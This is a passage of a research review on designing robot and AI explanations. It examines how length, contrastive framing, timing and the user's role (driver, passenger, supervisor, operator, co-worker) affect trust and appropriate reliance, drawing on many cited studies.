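When a robot speaks while it moves, designers also have to decide how often it should speak. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a robot guide dog that used a language model to produce spoken messages of at most eight words. Twelve people followed it along a hallway, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten wearing eye masks. One version mentioned only obstacles and spoke every three seconds. A second added the planned route at the same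 rate, and a third mentioned both every two seconds.

Satisfaction averaged 3.74 out of 5 for messages about obstacles and the route every three seconds, 3.30 for messages about obstacles alone, and 3.26 for the more frequent messages. Only the difference between the two message rates was significant after correction for multiple tests. The more frequent messages also used more camera frames each, so the rate was not the only thing that changed. Sighted people found the more frequent messages excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired people did not report being overloaded.

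People also disagreed about how much detail they wanted. One visually impaired participant found exact distances hard to picture and preferred words such as "near", while some sighted participants wanted the numbers. An explanation that covers more also has more chances to be wrong. When the route was added, the robot sometimes announced a turn that was not there.

### Grouping details instead of dropping them

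An explanation can sometimes be simpler without being false or leaving out anything important. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of simplifying explanations from a program that uses explicit rules to classify invented types of flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Suppose the program concludes that a flower has a scent because it has spiky leaves, grows in water and has a head larger than its leaves. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, that detail doesn't help tell them apart, so the explanation can omit it. If growing in mud leads to the same conclusion as growing in water, the explanation can group them as "water or mud".

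The researchers gave 99 people two examples of each type with explanations, then asked them to classify six new cases without explanations. People who had seen explanations with grouped details were significantly more accurate than people who had seen the full explanations, whether or not irrelevant details had also been removed. Removing irrelevant details without grouping the others did not significantly affect accuracy. People who had seen explanations with both changes answered significantly faster than people who had seen the full explanations or explanations with only the grouping.

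"Water or mud" is less specific than "water", but it gives more of the rule. Someone who has read only that a flower grows in water may not know what to do with one that grows in mud. The coffee robot could likewise say that it goes to the kitchen "when I can get a staff card", instead of describing whose card it used today. That would help a person predict its behaviour on other days.

These results are encouraging because the researchers tested people on new cases, but the evidence is not conclusive. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the groups ranged from 15 to 44 people. The researchers credit the gain in speed to removing details but report no significant gain from removal alone. They also removed only facts that made no difference to any case in the set, so the experiment does not show what happens when a designer drops a real cause to save space.

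People did not notice the benefit. Their confidence did not differ significantly between versions, and they rated all the explanations about equally useful. A designer who asked only for ratings would have seen no reason to group the details.

### Letting people ask for more

With progressive disclosure, a user first sees a short explanation and can then open more detail, so designers do not have to choose one length for everyone. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) traces the method to early word processors and the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and proposes it for explanations of intelligent systems. People usually explain things to one another when a situation calls for it, and progressive disclosure lets the user decide when that is. For a system that predicts a risk score, the user might first see the score and one sentence of explanation. A user who kept asking for more could reach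 a tool for changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes.

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 32 people assessed AI systems using explanations of the systems' training data, including why it was collected, what it contained and what it was for. The researchers compared summaries with detailed explanations, and presented each with and without progressive disclosure. Detailed explanations increased trust, perceived fairness and the feeling of understanding. People preferred them even though they required more mental effort. People felt they learned more with progressive disclosure, but it did not reliably reduce the effort.

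Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should embrace detail, but in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), they warn that people read only some parts of the detailed explanations and may have overestimated how much they knew. The researchers tried to measure understanding by asking people to name each system's strengths and weaknesses, but the answers were hard to score because people could draw different, defensible conclusions from the same information. The results are therefore better evidence that people like detail than that they learn from it. Even the detailed explanations took only moderate effort, averaging 3.5 out of 7, so progressive disclosure had little overload to relieve. It might help more with explanations that overwhelm people.

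Progressive disclosure also relies on people knowing when they need more detail. Someone who reads that a robot "could not continue" may be satisfied and never open the line about its battery. Robb and colleagues' results suggest that the first message should include the cause of a failure, while the history can be left for users to open with a button. Users can also narrow the explanation by asking a specific question, such as why the robot went to the kitchen instead of the shop.

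A robot could instead shorten its explanations as it learns what a user knows. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, designed a system that stores each fact a robot has explained to a person, with the date. It estimates the probability that the person still remembers the fact as

*P = e^(−λt)*

where *t* is the time since the explanation and *λ* sets how quickly the person is likely to forget. If *λ* were 0.1 per week, the probability would be about 90% after one week and 67% after four. When someone asks a related question, the system chooses one of four levels of detail, from a full explanation to a single sentence.

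The most successful design first wrote a full explanation and then shortened it, cutting detail only when the user had already heard something relevant. The researchers tested it in simulated conversations for a kitchen robot and a hospital robot, but have not yet tested it with people. The design relies on users remembering earlier explanations, which people may have skimmed or misunderstood.

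## How can an explanation be cut to the part the user asked about?

The coffee robot had six reasons for fetching its own card, but someone who asks about the card may need only one or two of them. Someone who expected the robot to borrow a colleague's card is asking a different question from someone who expected it to go to the shop. If the robot knows which alternative the person had in mind, it can leave out the reasons unrelated to that choice.

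### Questions that contain an alternative

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reviews research in philosophy and psychology which suggests that people who ask "Why X?" usually mean "Why X instead of Y?". Philosophers call X the fact and Y the foil. A contrastive explanation answers this question by giving only what made the difference between X and Y. People often don't state the foil, so the listener has to guess it.

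The right answer depends on the foil, which is the alternative the user has in mind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo drinking a glass of water. "He was thirsty" explains why he drank water instead of nothing, but not why he drank water instead of tea. "He hates tea" explains only why he chose water over tea.

A program can limit its explanation to the features that distinguish its answer from the one the user expected. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a program that sorts insects and spiders by their features. If a user asks why it labelled a picture as a beetle instead of a spider, it can answer that the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. That answer doesn't help a user who expected a fly, which also has six legs. For that user, the program can cite the number of eyes, because in its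 simplified model a beetle has two and a fly has five.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out that the fact and the foil must be incompatible. It makes no sense to ask why the coffee robot fetched its card instead of going to the kitchen, because it did both. Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, which ask why the system did something, from "what if" questions, which ask about something that did not happen.

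### The coffee robot's goal-plan tree

Winikoff's method for answering contrastive questions uses a goal-plan tree, which sets out an agent's goals and the ways it can achieve them. The coffee robot's tree looks like this:

- **Get coffee** (choose one)
  - **Get kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - **Get a staff card** (choose one)
      - Fetch own card, if the robot has one
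      - Fetch a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - **Get office coffee**, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to the office
    - Get a coffee pod
    - Get the coffee
  - **Get shop coffee**, if the robot has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get the coffee

The goals are in bold, and the other lines are actions. For some goals the robot has to complete every step, and for others it chooses one option. Actions can have requirements and effects. For example, the robot must be in the kitchen and have a card to get coffee there, and fetching a card meets the second requirement.

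### Collecting the reasons

The method extends an earlier one by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, which explained actions by desires, beliefs and valuings, the three kinds of reason in Malle's theory. To answer "Why did you fetch your own card?", the program starts at that action and works up the tree:

1. **Desires.** It collects the goals above the action but skips any goal with a choice of options, because the chosen option is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies that the robot wanted coffee. This gives one factor.
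2. **Beliefs.** It collects the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. The robot had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was out. This gives three factors.
3. **Valuings.** It collects the robot's preferences over options that were available but not chosen. The robot preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. This gives two factors.

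For an action later in the plan, the program also includes the conditions that earlier actions required. It leaves out those the robot brought about itself, such as being at the shop after going there.

### Removing what both options share

Suppose that the user instead asks, "Why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?" The program finds the lowest goal that the two actions have in common, which is "get a staff card". The robot would have had the same reasons for reaching this point whichever card it fetched, so the program removes them:

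| Factor | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | No | Both cards serve this goal |
| A staff card was available | No | It explains the choice of the kitchen |
| Ann was out | No | It explains the choice of the kitchen |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | It explains the choice of the kitchen |
| Had its own card | Yes | It made this option possible |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | It decided between the two cards |

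Only two of the six factors remain, so the robot can say, "I had my own card, and I would rather use mine than a colleague's."

The program also drops the requirements of earlier actions, because someone who asks about a particular action has presumably found nothing odd in the actions before it. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation.

How much the filter shortens an explanation depends on the foil, the alternative the user asks about. If the user asks why the robot fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the two options separate at the top of the tree. Winikoff's rules then keep all six factors, including Ann's absence and the robot's preference for its own card, although neither helps to compare the kitchen with the shop. A person would probably say only that they preferred the kitchen coffee. The filter reliably removes reasons above the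 point where the options separate, but it can keep irrelevant ones at or below that point.

If the user names no foil, the program goes through every action it could have taken instead and keeps any factor that would appear in the answer for at least one of them. For the coffee robot, this again keeps all six factors, so the user has to name a foil to get a shorter answer.

To measure how much the filter typically shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 goals and actions, and compared the number of factors in the full and contrastive explanations for every action and possible foil. When the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant, however long the full one was. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for the trees of a lift controller and a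 delivery system. These results show that the method can keep explanations short for complicated agents, but they don't show whether people find the shorter explanations better.

### What people made of the shorter answers

Winikoff tested that in an online survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People read three scenarios about each system and, depending on their group, got a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or none. Of the 161 respondents, Winikoff excluded 30 for failing attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104.

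People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people who read full ones. Median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, about half a point higher than with full explanations. People who read no explanation were in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from either other group.

In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex, but these readers were not significantly more likely to say that their explanations had too much detail.

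In two of the three drone scenarios, the full explanation mentioned a task to guide a rescuer, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions left out this confusing statement, so some of the drone's advantage in trust may also have come from removing an error.

At the end, everyone compared the two explanations for all six scenarios:

| What the system did | Statements in full explanation | Contrastive explanation | Preferred version |
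|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | The ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed the batter by hand | 3 | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | 4 | It had a spatula | Full |
| Drone flew towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the station yet | Full |
| Drone handed over supplies | 7 | It was with the rescuer and had supplies still to deliver | No significant preference |
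| Drone flew towards the depot | 7 | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No significant preference |

Length alone doesn't explain these preferences. The first three contrastive explanations all give a single fact, but people preferred two of them to the full version and rejected the third. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, by Winikoff and Sidorenko, reports an earlier survey that found evidence that explanations with only one factor were too short. One fact may be enough if it is the one people were wondering about.

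The survey provides little evidence that contrastive explanations improved understanding. Winikoff asked people whether they understood how the system had made its decision, but did not test them. Those who read contrastive explanations gave significantly higher ratings in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). Six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. Winikoff also cites a study of self-driving cars that found no significant difference in understanding between contrastive and ordinary "why" explanations. However, people who received contrastive explanations were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

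Both systems behaved correctly in every scenario, so it was reasonable for people to trust them, but we cannot tell from the survey whether contrastive explanations help people notice mistakes. These explanations could make some mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the drone flew to the charging station because a faulty sensor reported a low battery. The full explanation includes the low battery, so a supervisor who knew the battery was charged could spot the fault. The contrastive explanation leaves out the battery and includes only the fact that the drone was not at the station yet.

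### When the robot answers the wrong question

The two contrastive explanations that people liked least show what can happen when the program's foil differs from the user's. In one, the program compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by tossing, so it answered that it had a spatula. But someone watching might want to know why it was flipping the pancake now. The reason was that the first side was ready. The program had filtered this out because it was equally true of tossing. Winikoff thinks this mismatch may explain why people preferred the full version.

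The explanation of the drone's trip to the charging station seems to have the same problem. The program explained why the drone was flying to the station instead of charging there. But the drone had just agreed to guide a rescuer, so people probably wanted to know why it was flying to the station instead of to the rescuer. They had already read in the scenario that its battery was low, but only the full explanation gave this as a reason for the trip.

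Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the foil. Davies and Esfandiari's method in *Ex-Plan* requires them to, and also uses the record of what the program did. In their example, a robot orders beer online and the user asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. With Winikoff's method, the answer would be that there was no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan also finds the moment in the record when the robot stopped believing there was beer there, which could help the user check whether the robot was mistaken.

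Ex-Plan finds a condition that ruled out the foil, so it can't always explain why the robot preferred one option when both were possible. That would be a problem for the question about the coffee robot's card, since a colleague's card was also available. Davies and Esfandiari ran the method on three simulated agents but did not test its explanations with people.

A system could also predict the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. They first trained a model on the choices of other people without expert knowledge. One character, Natalie, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended Pilates, and the explanation compared it with resistance training, which the model predicted many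 people would choose. According to the explanation, resistance training might build more muscle, but Pilates would do more for Natalie's flexibility.

People completed five tasks without help, 14 with the help assigned to their group, and then five more without help. The table gives their accuracy on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five:

| Help during the middle tasks | Later accuracy without help |
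|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with its advantages | 39% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own choice | 43% |
| Comparison with a predicted choice | 47% |

People who saw comparisons with predicted choices learned significantly more than people who saw only the recommendation's advantages. Their lead over people who saw random comparisons was only marginally significant, so the evidence that it matters which alternative is compared is weaker. Comparisons with people's own choices did not produce significantly more learning than the advantages alone, even though those choices should have been the best alternatives to compare. This may be partly because people saw no comparison when they had chosen the same exercise as the AI, and because they had to choose before they received any help.

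This experiment, unlike Winikoff's survey, measured what people could do afterwards. However, it tested whether they had learned to choose exercises, not whether they had learned to predict the AI or notice its mistakes.

### Choosing facts when nobody has named an alternative

Someone may be surprised by what a robot does but not ask about it. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied when people want an explanation and what they want it to contain. In one example, a user asks a kitchen robot to put used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot goes to the dishwasher and opens it instead of going to the table.

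The researchers surveyed 33 students and academics about six situations like this. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a person wanted an explanation by 3.3. If someone was equally likely to want one or not, for example, one more point of surprise would raise the probability from 50% to about 77%. People also rated how useful six kinds of explanation were:

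| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| Key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher example, the key fact is that the door was closed. The low score for goals makes sense because the users had given the robot its task, so they already knew its goal. In the household survey by Kopecka and colleagues, where the robot acted without a stated request, people found goals nearly as useful as beliefs.

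Wang and colleagues used these results to design a program that determines when to explain. For each action, it keeps a list of the actions a user expects next. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it, so that it doesn't explain the same sequence again. The explanation gives the conditions behind the robot's current plan and the steps it will take to change them, such as opening the closed door.

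This method needs no foil, but it identifies only that an action was unexpected, not what the user expected instead. It also assumes that one explanation is enough for the user to expect the action next time. The researchers demonstrated it on a simulated robot but did not test it with users. Their survey measured only how useful people thought the explanations were.

### Giving only the next key point

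When a user doesn't understand a whole plan, a robot can explain just the first important step they have missed. Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, developed a way to find that step, using a simulated agent that must collect a key, go through a door and reach a goal on a grid.

The program first looks for steps that are hard to avoid. It simulates a few random moves from each point on the best route and then lets the agent continue towards the goal:

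*importance of a point = simulations that return to the point ÷ all simulations from it*

If 80 of 100 simulated detours return to the door, its importance is 0.8. A point the agent can easily go around has low importance. On the test grid, this process picked out getting the key, going through the door and reaching the goal as subgoals. The program then compares these subgoals with the route the user has in mind and keeps the ones that the user's route misses. If the user is wrong about where the door is, the agent shows only how it gets through the door.

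Sakai and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people. In the first, people rated the subgoals as more concise than the full route, and better in every respect than randomly chosen steps. But the subgoals scored only 3.38 for whether people could predict the agent's route. The researchers recommend showing the full route to anyone who wants to understand the whole process. Overall ratings correlated strongly with whether people felt able to predict the route (r = 0.74) but hardly at all with how concise they found the explanation (r = 0.08).

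In the second experiment, people had to understand why the agent was about to take its next action. Showing only the first missing step scored higher for conciseness than showing all the missing steps, with no other significant difference, but its overall ratings varied more. Some people were satisfied to learn that the agent needed the key, while others wanted to know what it would do afterwards. The method also requires knowing the route the user imagined, which a real robot would have to ask about or guess.

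### When selecting steps made things worse

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, found a clearer disadvantage to leaving steps out. Their program explains a robot's route across a grid by describing only the moves that matter most. At each square, it compares the best and worst moves available. From one square, for example, the expected remaining distance is about 5.7 squares if the robot goes east and 9.7 if it goes south. Because of this gap of 4, the program treats the choice as critical and includes it in the explanation. For one seven-move route, the program described only four moves and added that the other choices made no difference.

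In one study, 100 people saw three maps with seven kinds of explanation. They gave lower ratings for understanding and trust when they saw only the critical moves than when they saw every move. When asked to choose, 57.7% preferred seeing every move and 26.3% preferred seeing only the critical ones.

People said they understood a single move better if the robot explained that it led to the shortest route or kept more options open. Only the shortest-route reason clearly raised trust. An explanation that gave reasons for just the critical moves did not improve understanding as much as the researchers had hoped. They attribute this partly to the moves it left out.

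Chen and colleagues call these explanations contrastive because the program compares each move with its alternatives. But nobody had asked why the robot made one move instead of another, so the program had no question to guide what it left out. People were looking at a whole route, and the shorter version left gaps in it. An answer about the coffee robot's card can omit shared reasons without creating the same kind of gap, because the user already knows what the robot did.

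The shorter explanations did save time, and the researchers expect the time saved to matter more on much larger maps or in a self-driving car. They tested only small maps, and they measured understanding by people's own ratings.

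## How do time pressure, risk and the user's role change what helps?

The best explanation depends partly on whether the person has to take over from the machine, supervise it from afar, work beside it or just ride in it, because these roles leave different amounts of time and attention. Someone looking at a robot's route on a screen can study an explanation for as long as they like, but a driver whose car is about to brake has about a second. A supervisor may have another job to do while the robot works. The best explanation also depends on how often the machine is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

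Some experiments on these roles observed what people did, while others recorded only what people thought:

| Role | Task | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Steer a car that brakes by itself | Driving errors, and opinions of the car |
| Passenger | Ride in a car that drives itself | Trust and other ratings only |
| Supervisor with another job | Play a video game while checking on a robot | Attention to the game, robot errors reported, and trust |
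| Remote operator | Steer a robot around obstacles by following its instructions | Wrong moves, collisions, time, and trust |
| Co-worker | Watch videos of a robot that can't finish its work | Trust, and whether people knew the cause |
| Searcher | Decide whether to act on a robot's safety advice | Advice followed, correct decisions, and trust |
| Evacuee | Follow a robot or a crowd to an exit | The exit people chose, and how long they took |

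### Drivers who share control

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages on 64 students in a driving simulator at Stanford University. The students sat in half of a Ford Mustang, facing three large screens, and drove a 12-kilometre course through city, suburbs and highway. They did the driving, but the car braked by itself when a hazard such as debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, three of the four groups heard a message:

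- **Action ("how"):** "Car is braking."
- **Reason ("why"):** "Obstacle ahead."
- **Both:** "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

The researchers recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the number of times the car ran over the edge differed significantly. It averaged 2.81 for drivers who heard only the action and 1.06 for drivers who heard both the action and the reason.

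In the study by Koo and colleagues, adding the reason for an action helped drivers who also heard the action, but the reason alone made no difference compared with silence. Their conclusion that "why" messages led to better driving is therefore too broad. The evidence is also weaker than it suggests, because the test result for road-edge errors corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, and a strict correction for six measures would require one below about 0.008.

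Drivers who heard a reason rated the car higher on a single scale of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed. According to Koo and colleagues, drivers liked the reason alone best and felt most negative about the combined message, even though drivers who heard it drove most safely. The scores for those feelings are hard to interpret, however, because the combined message has the highest score, and Koo and colleagues say that higher scores mean more positive feelings.

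The researchers suspect, but did not test, that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which it did not control. Alternatively, the message may have been little use because drivers could feel the car braking, whereas "Obstacle ahead" signalled that they should look at the road. The researchers recommend the combined message for critical situations and the reason alone for less serious ones.

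These results show whether drivers kept doing their own part of the job, but not whether they relied on the car appropriately. The researchers describe no false alarms, so drivers never had to decide whether the braking was a mistake.

Taking over from a faulty system is harder, because the driver first has to notice the fault. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays for silent failures, in which automated driving goes wrong without a warning. The displays showed drivers one of two kinds of information, or both. The first kind raised trust, whether shown alone or with the second. The second kind, shown alone, gave drivers significantly better awareness of the situation than either no display or both kinds together. Awareness strongly predicted whether drivers took over, so the display that produced the most trust may not be the best one for a driver who has to step in.

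In a driving simulation, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. This is dangerous in a car that may need the driver's help at any moment, though it may be reasonable in one that never does.

### Passengers and early notice

When a car does all the driving, the person inside mostly needs to know what is about to happen. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) had 32 people ride in a simulator under four conditions. The car explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked the person to approve the action. According to Newman's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, the situations included an approaching police vehicle, a swerving vehicle and a vehicle stopped at the side of the road.

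Explanations raised trust only when the car gave them before acting, and people preferred this to the other three conditions. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between conditions, contrary to the prediction that more information would reduce both. People judged the car to be less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it explained its plan and then acted, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself.

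Du and colleagues used only questionnaires, so they did not show that people given early explanations would step in at better moments. Early explanations also require the car to predict what it will do. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said in a University of Michigan article by Thomas that such explanations would depend on better information about roads and traffic. A car that announces a lane change and then cancels it might lose the trust it gained by explaining early.

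Passengers may also need less detail than designers expect. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) compared three amounts of spoken information in highly automated vehicles, for sighted people and for blind or visually impaired people. Average trust was significantly higher with the medium amount (3.97) and the largest (3.94) than with the smallest (3.10), but going from the medium amount to the largest did not raise trust further. Sighted people reported a higher mental load than blind or visually impaired people, regardless of the amount. These measures were also ratings, so they don't show whether people could notice a mistake.

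### Supervisors with another job

A supervisor who has to watch a robot constantly gets little else done. "Neglect tolerance" is the extent to which people can leave a robot alone. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, measured it by having 60 people play the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a patterned map beside them. People had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as one with a comet on it. They couldn't pause the game, so they risked crashing in Snake when they looked at the robot.

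The researchers told everyone which squares to watch for. They also told half of the people that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets". Everyone watched three runs of about a minute each, one without an error, one with an early error and one with a late error. The researchers said each run used a different robot, although it was always the same one.

In the first two runs, people who had heard the explanation pressed more game keys and crashed less often, but the difference had disappeared by the third run. Both groups reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately, so the better play did not seem to come from neglecting supervision. The researchers conclude that an explanation helps while a robot is new, until people have seen enough of its behaviour to work without one.

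This evidence is tentative. The effect of the explanation changed significantly across the three runs (p = 0.045 for key presses and 0.014 for crashes), but the differences within individual runs were not significant. Everyone also saw the three maps in the same order, so the effect may have disappeared because of the last map rather than because people gained experience.

The explanation did not change people's trust ratings. Rosenthal and Carter take this to mean that questionnaires miss small changes in reliance, though the questionnaires did detect a fall in trust after the robot made an error. People who had heard the explanation gave the robot higher malfunction ratings when it made an error than when it did not, but this difference was not significant for people who had not heard it. A statement of what the robot is meant to do may therefore help people judge what they can safely ignore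 and give them a standard for recognising a fault.

Here, a single clause given before the work began was enough to have some effect. It took none of the supervisor's attention during the run, unlike a message that arrives mid-game.

### Remote operators with a time limit

Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, tested messages during the work itself. They had 60 engineering students operate a robot in a simulated clinic. The robot drove itself until it reached an obstacle, then told the student how to steer around it. Afterwards it went on to a patient, whose vital signs the student had to check. Each student tried three kinds of guidance:

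| Guidance | When it came | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps | One at a time, during the manoeuvre | "Turn left 90 degrees", then "Move forward" |
| Brief steps | One at a time, during the manoeuvre | "Turn left and move forward" |
| Single message | Once, before the manoeuvre | "Turn left, then turn right and then right again and finally turn left" |

Half of the students had 70 seconds to pass each obstacle, and the others had no time limit. With or without the limit, both step-by-step versions led to fewer collisions, wrong moves and requests for help than the single message. They also saved time and increased trust. Much of the advantage probably came from students not having to remember a sequence of turns while steering. The single message was also vaguer, because it left out when to move forward.

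Without the time limit, detailed steps led to significantly fewer collisions, wrong moves and requests for help than brief steps, but with the limit, the two did not differ significantly. Kumar and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the benefit of detail differed between the two groups, so these results do not establish that detail stops helping when people are in a hurry. Detailed steps did not significantly slow people down in either group.

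The interviews also suggest that hurried people don't always want short messages. Under the time limit, 43% of students preferred the detailed steps and 40% the brief ones. Some found the detail calming because they could follow it without thinking, while others felt it held them back. The students had programmed robots but had never operated one remotely. They may have needed more help than the underwater-vehicle experts, who knew such machines well and preferred terse messages.

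These messages told people what to do but not why the robot had chosen the route. The researchers observed whether people followed the guidance, but the guidance was always right. A student who understood the robot's reasons might have been better able to notice a bad instruction.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish urgency from task criticality, which is how serious the consequences would be if something went wrong. Their experiment varied only the time limit. They suggest brief step-by-step guidance for search and rescue, which is both urgent and critical, and more detail for assembly work that has to be accurate but is not urgent. These suggestions are reasonable, but the experiment did not test either kind of work.

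### Co-workers and failures

When a robot works beside someone, an early warning could give that person time to fix a problem before the robot fails. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared early warnings with explanations given after a failure. The robot had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. Its program was a behaviour tree, which sets out the order of a robot's actions and what to do if one fails. By itself, this program could identify a failed action but not the cause.

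The researchers therefore added "assumption checkers", which test whether the conditions for each action hold, such as whether the robot has an up-to-date camera image. If a check fails, the robot can report the problem before trying the action. The researchers filmed the robot with three kinds of message:

- **Bare report, after the failure:** "I could not complete my task."
- **Explanation, after the failure:** what the robot had failed to do and which action had failed, such as that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one.
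- **Warning, before the failure:** the condition that did not hold, and what the robot would therefore be unable to do.

In an online study, 186 people each watched three videos, one with each kind of message and one with each kind of failure. The table shows how many identified the true cause:

| Cause | Bare report | Explanation after | Warning before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
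| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.66 for the bare report, 4.08 for the explanation and 4.47 for the warning. Of the 186 people, 127 chose the warning as their favourite message.

However, the warning differed from the explanation in content as well as timing. The warning stated the condition that caused the problem, while the explanation stated only the action that failed. "I could not detect a screw" could mean that the bin was empty or that the camera was faulty, and when the bin was empty, 52% of people who heard the explanation thought it held screws that the robot could not detect. The warning's advantage in diagnosis may therefore come from naming the cause. In the experiment by Robb and colleagues, naming the cause also helped people identify faults.

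Content seems to have affected how people judged timing. The bare report and the explanation came at the same point, but people rated the explanation's timing as significantly more appropriate (4.35 against 3.76 out of 7). To separate the effects of content and timing, researchers would have to give some people an explanation of the cause before the failure and give others the same explanation after it.

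LeMasurier and colleagues did not observe reliance or repairs, because their participants only watched videos. In a real workshop, an early warning would be most useful if someone could refill the bin before the robot reached for a screw. It would be less useful if the robot could solve the problem itself. One participant thought it made sense for the robot to try that first.

### Advice from a robot that makes mistakes

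A simulated reconnaissance mission provides better evidence about appropriate reliance, because the robot was sometimes wrong and people could reject its advice. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, analysed the decisions of 140 people who searched a town with a robot scout. The robot inspected each building and reported whether it was safe, and the person then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off took about a minute. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation and had to restart the mission.

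One robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera, so it could miss armed gunmen and declare a dangerous building safe. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, describe the faulty robot as 80% accurate, although the original paper puts its errors at 16.7%. Some people received only the robot's recommendation. Others also learned how confident it was, as a percentage, or what each of its sensors had detected. The results for the faulty robot were:

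| Message | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% | 4.31 |
| Recommendation and confidence | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% | 6.15 |
| Recommendation and sensor reports | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 6.07 |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved decisions, mission success and trust. The share of advice that people followed did not differ significantly, so the explanations seem mainly to have changed which advice they followed. Measuring only how often people agreed with the robot would have missed the benefit.

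Always obeying the robot would have been correct about 80% of the time. People given no explanation did worse than that. They apparently knew that the robot made mistakes but could not tell when. People given either explanation did better than if they had always obeyed.

The explanations helped because they contained clues to the robot's errors. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up hostile talk. This conflict lowered the robot's confidence, and people who received the sensor reports could see the conflict themselves. Explanations that sounded equally certain whether the advice was right or wrong would not have helped people tell the difference.

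With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference on any measure. People made correct decisions 93.4% of the time without an explanation, 93.0% with sensor reports and 87.8% with confidence figures. This robot made no errors, so an explanation could only help by persuading people to follow advice they might otherwise reject. How much an explanation helps therefore depends on the system's error rate, and a designer who tests explanations only on correct advice may conclude that they are useless.

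The stakes determine how people should use a confidence figure. In this task, it is worth putting on the gear when

*probability of danger × time lost by dying > time needed for the gear*

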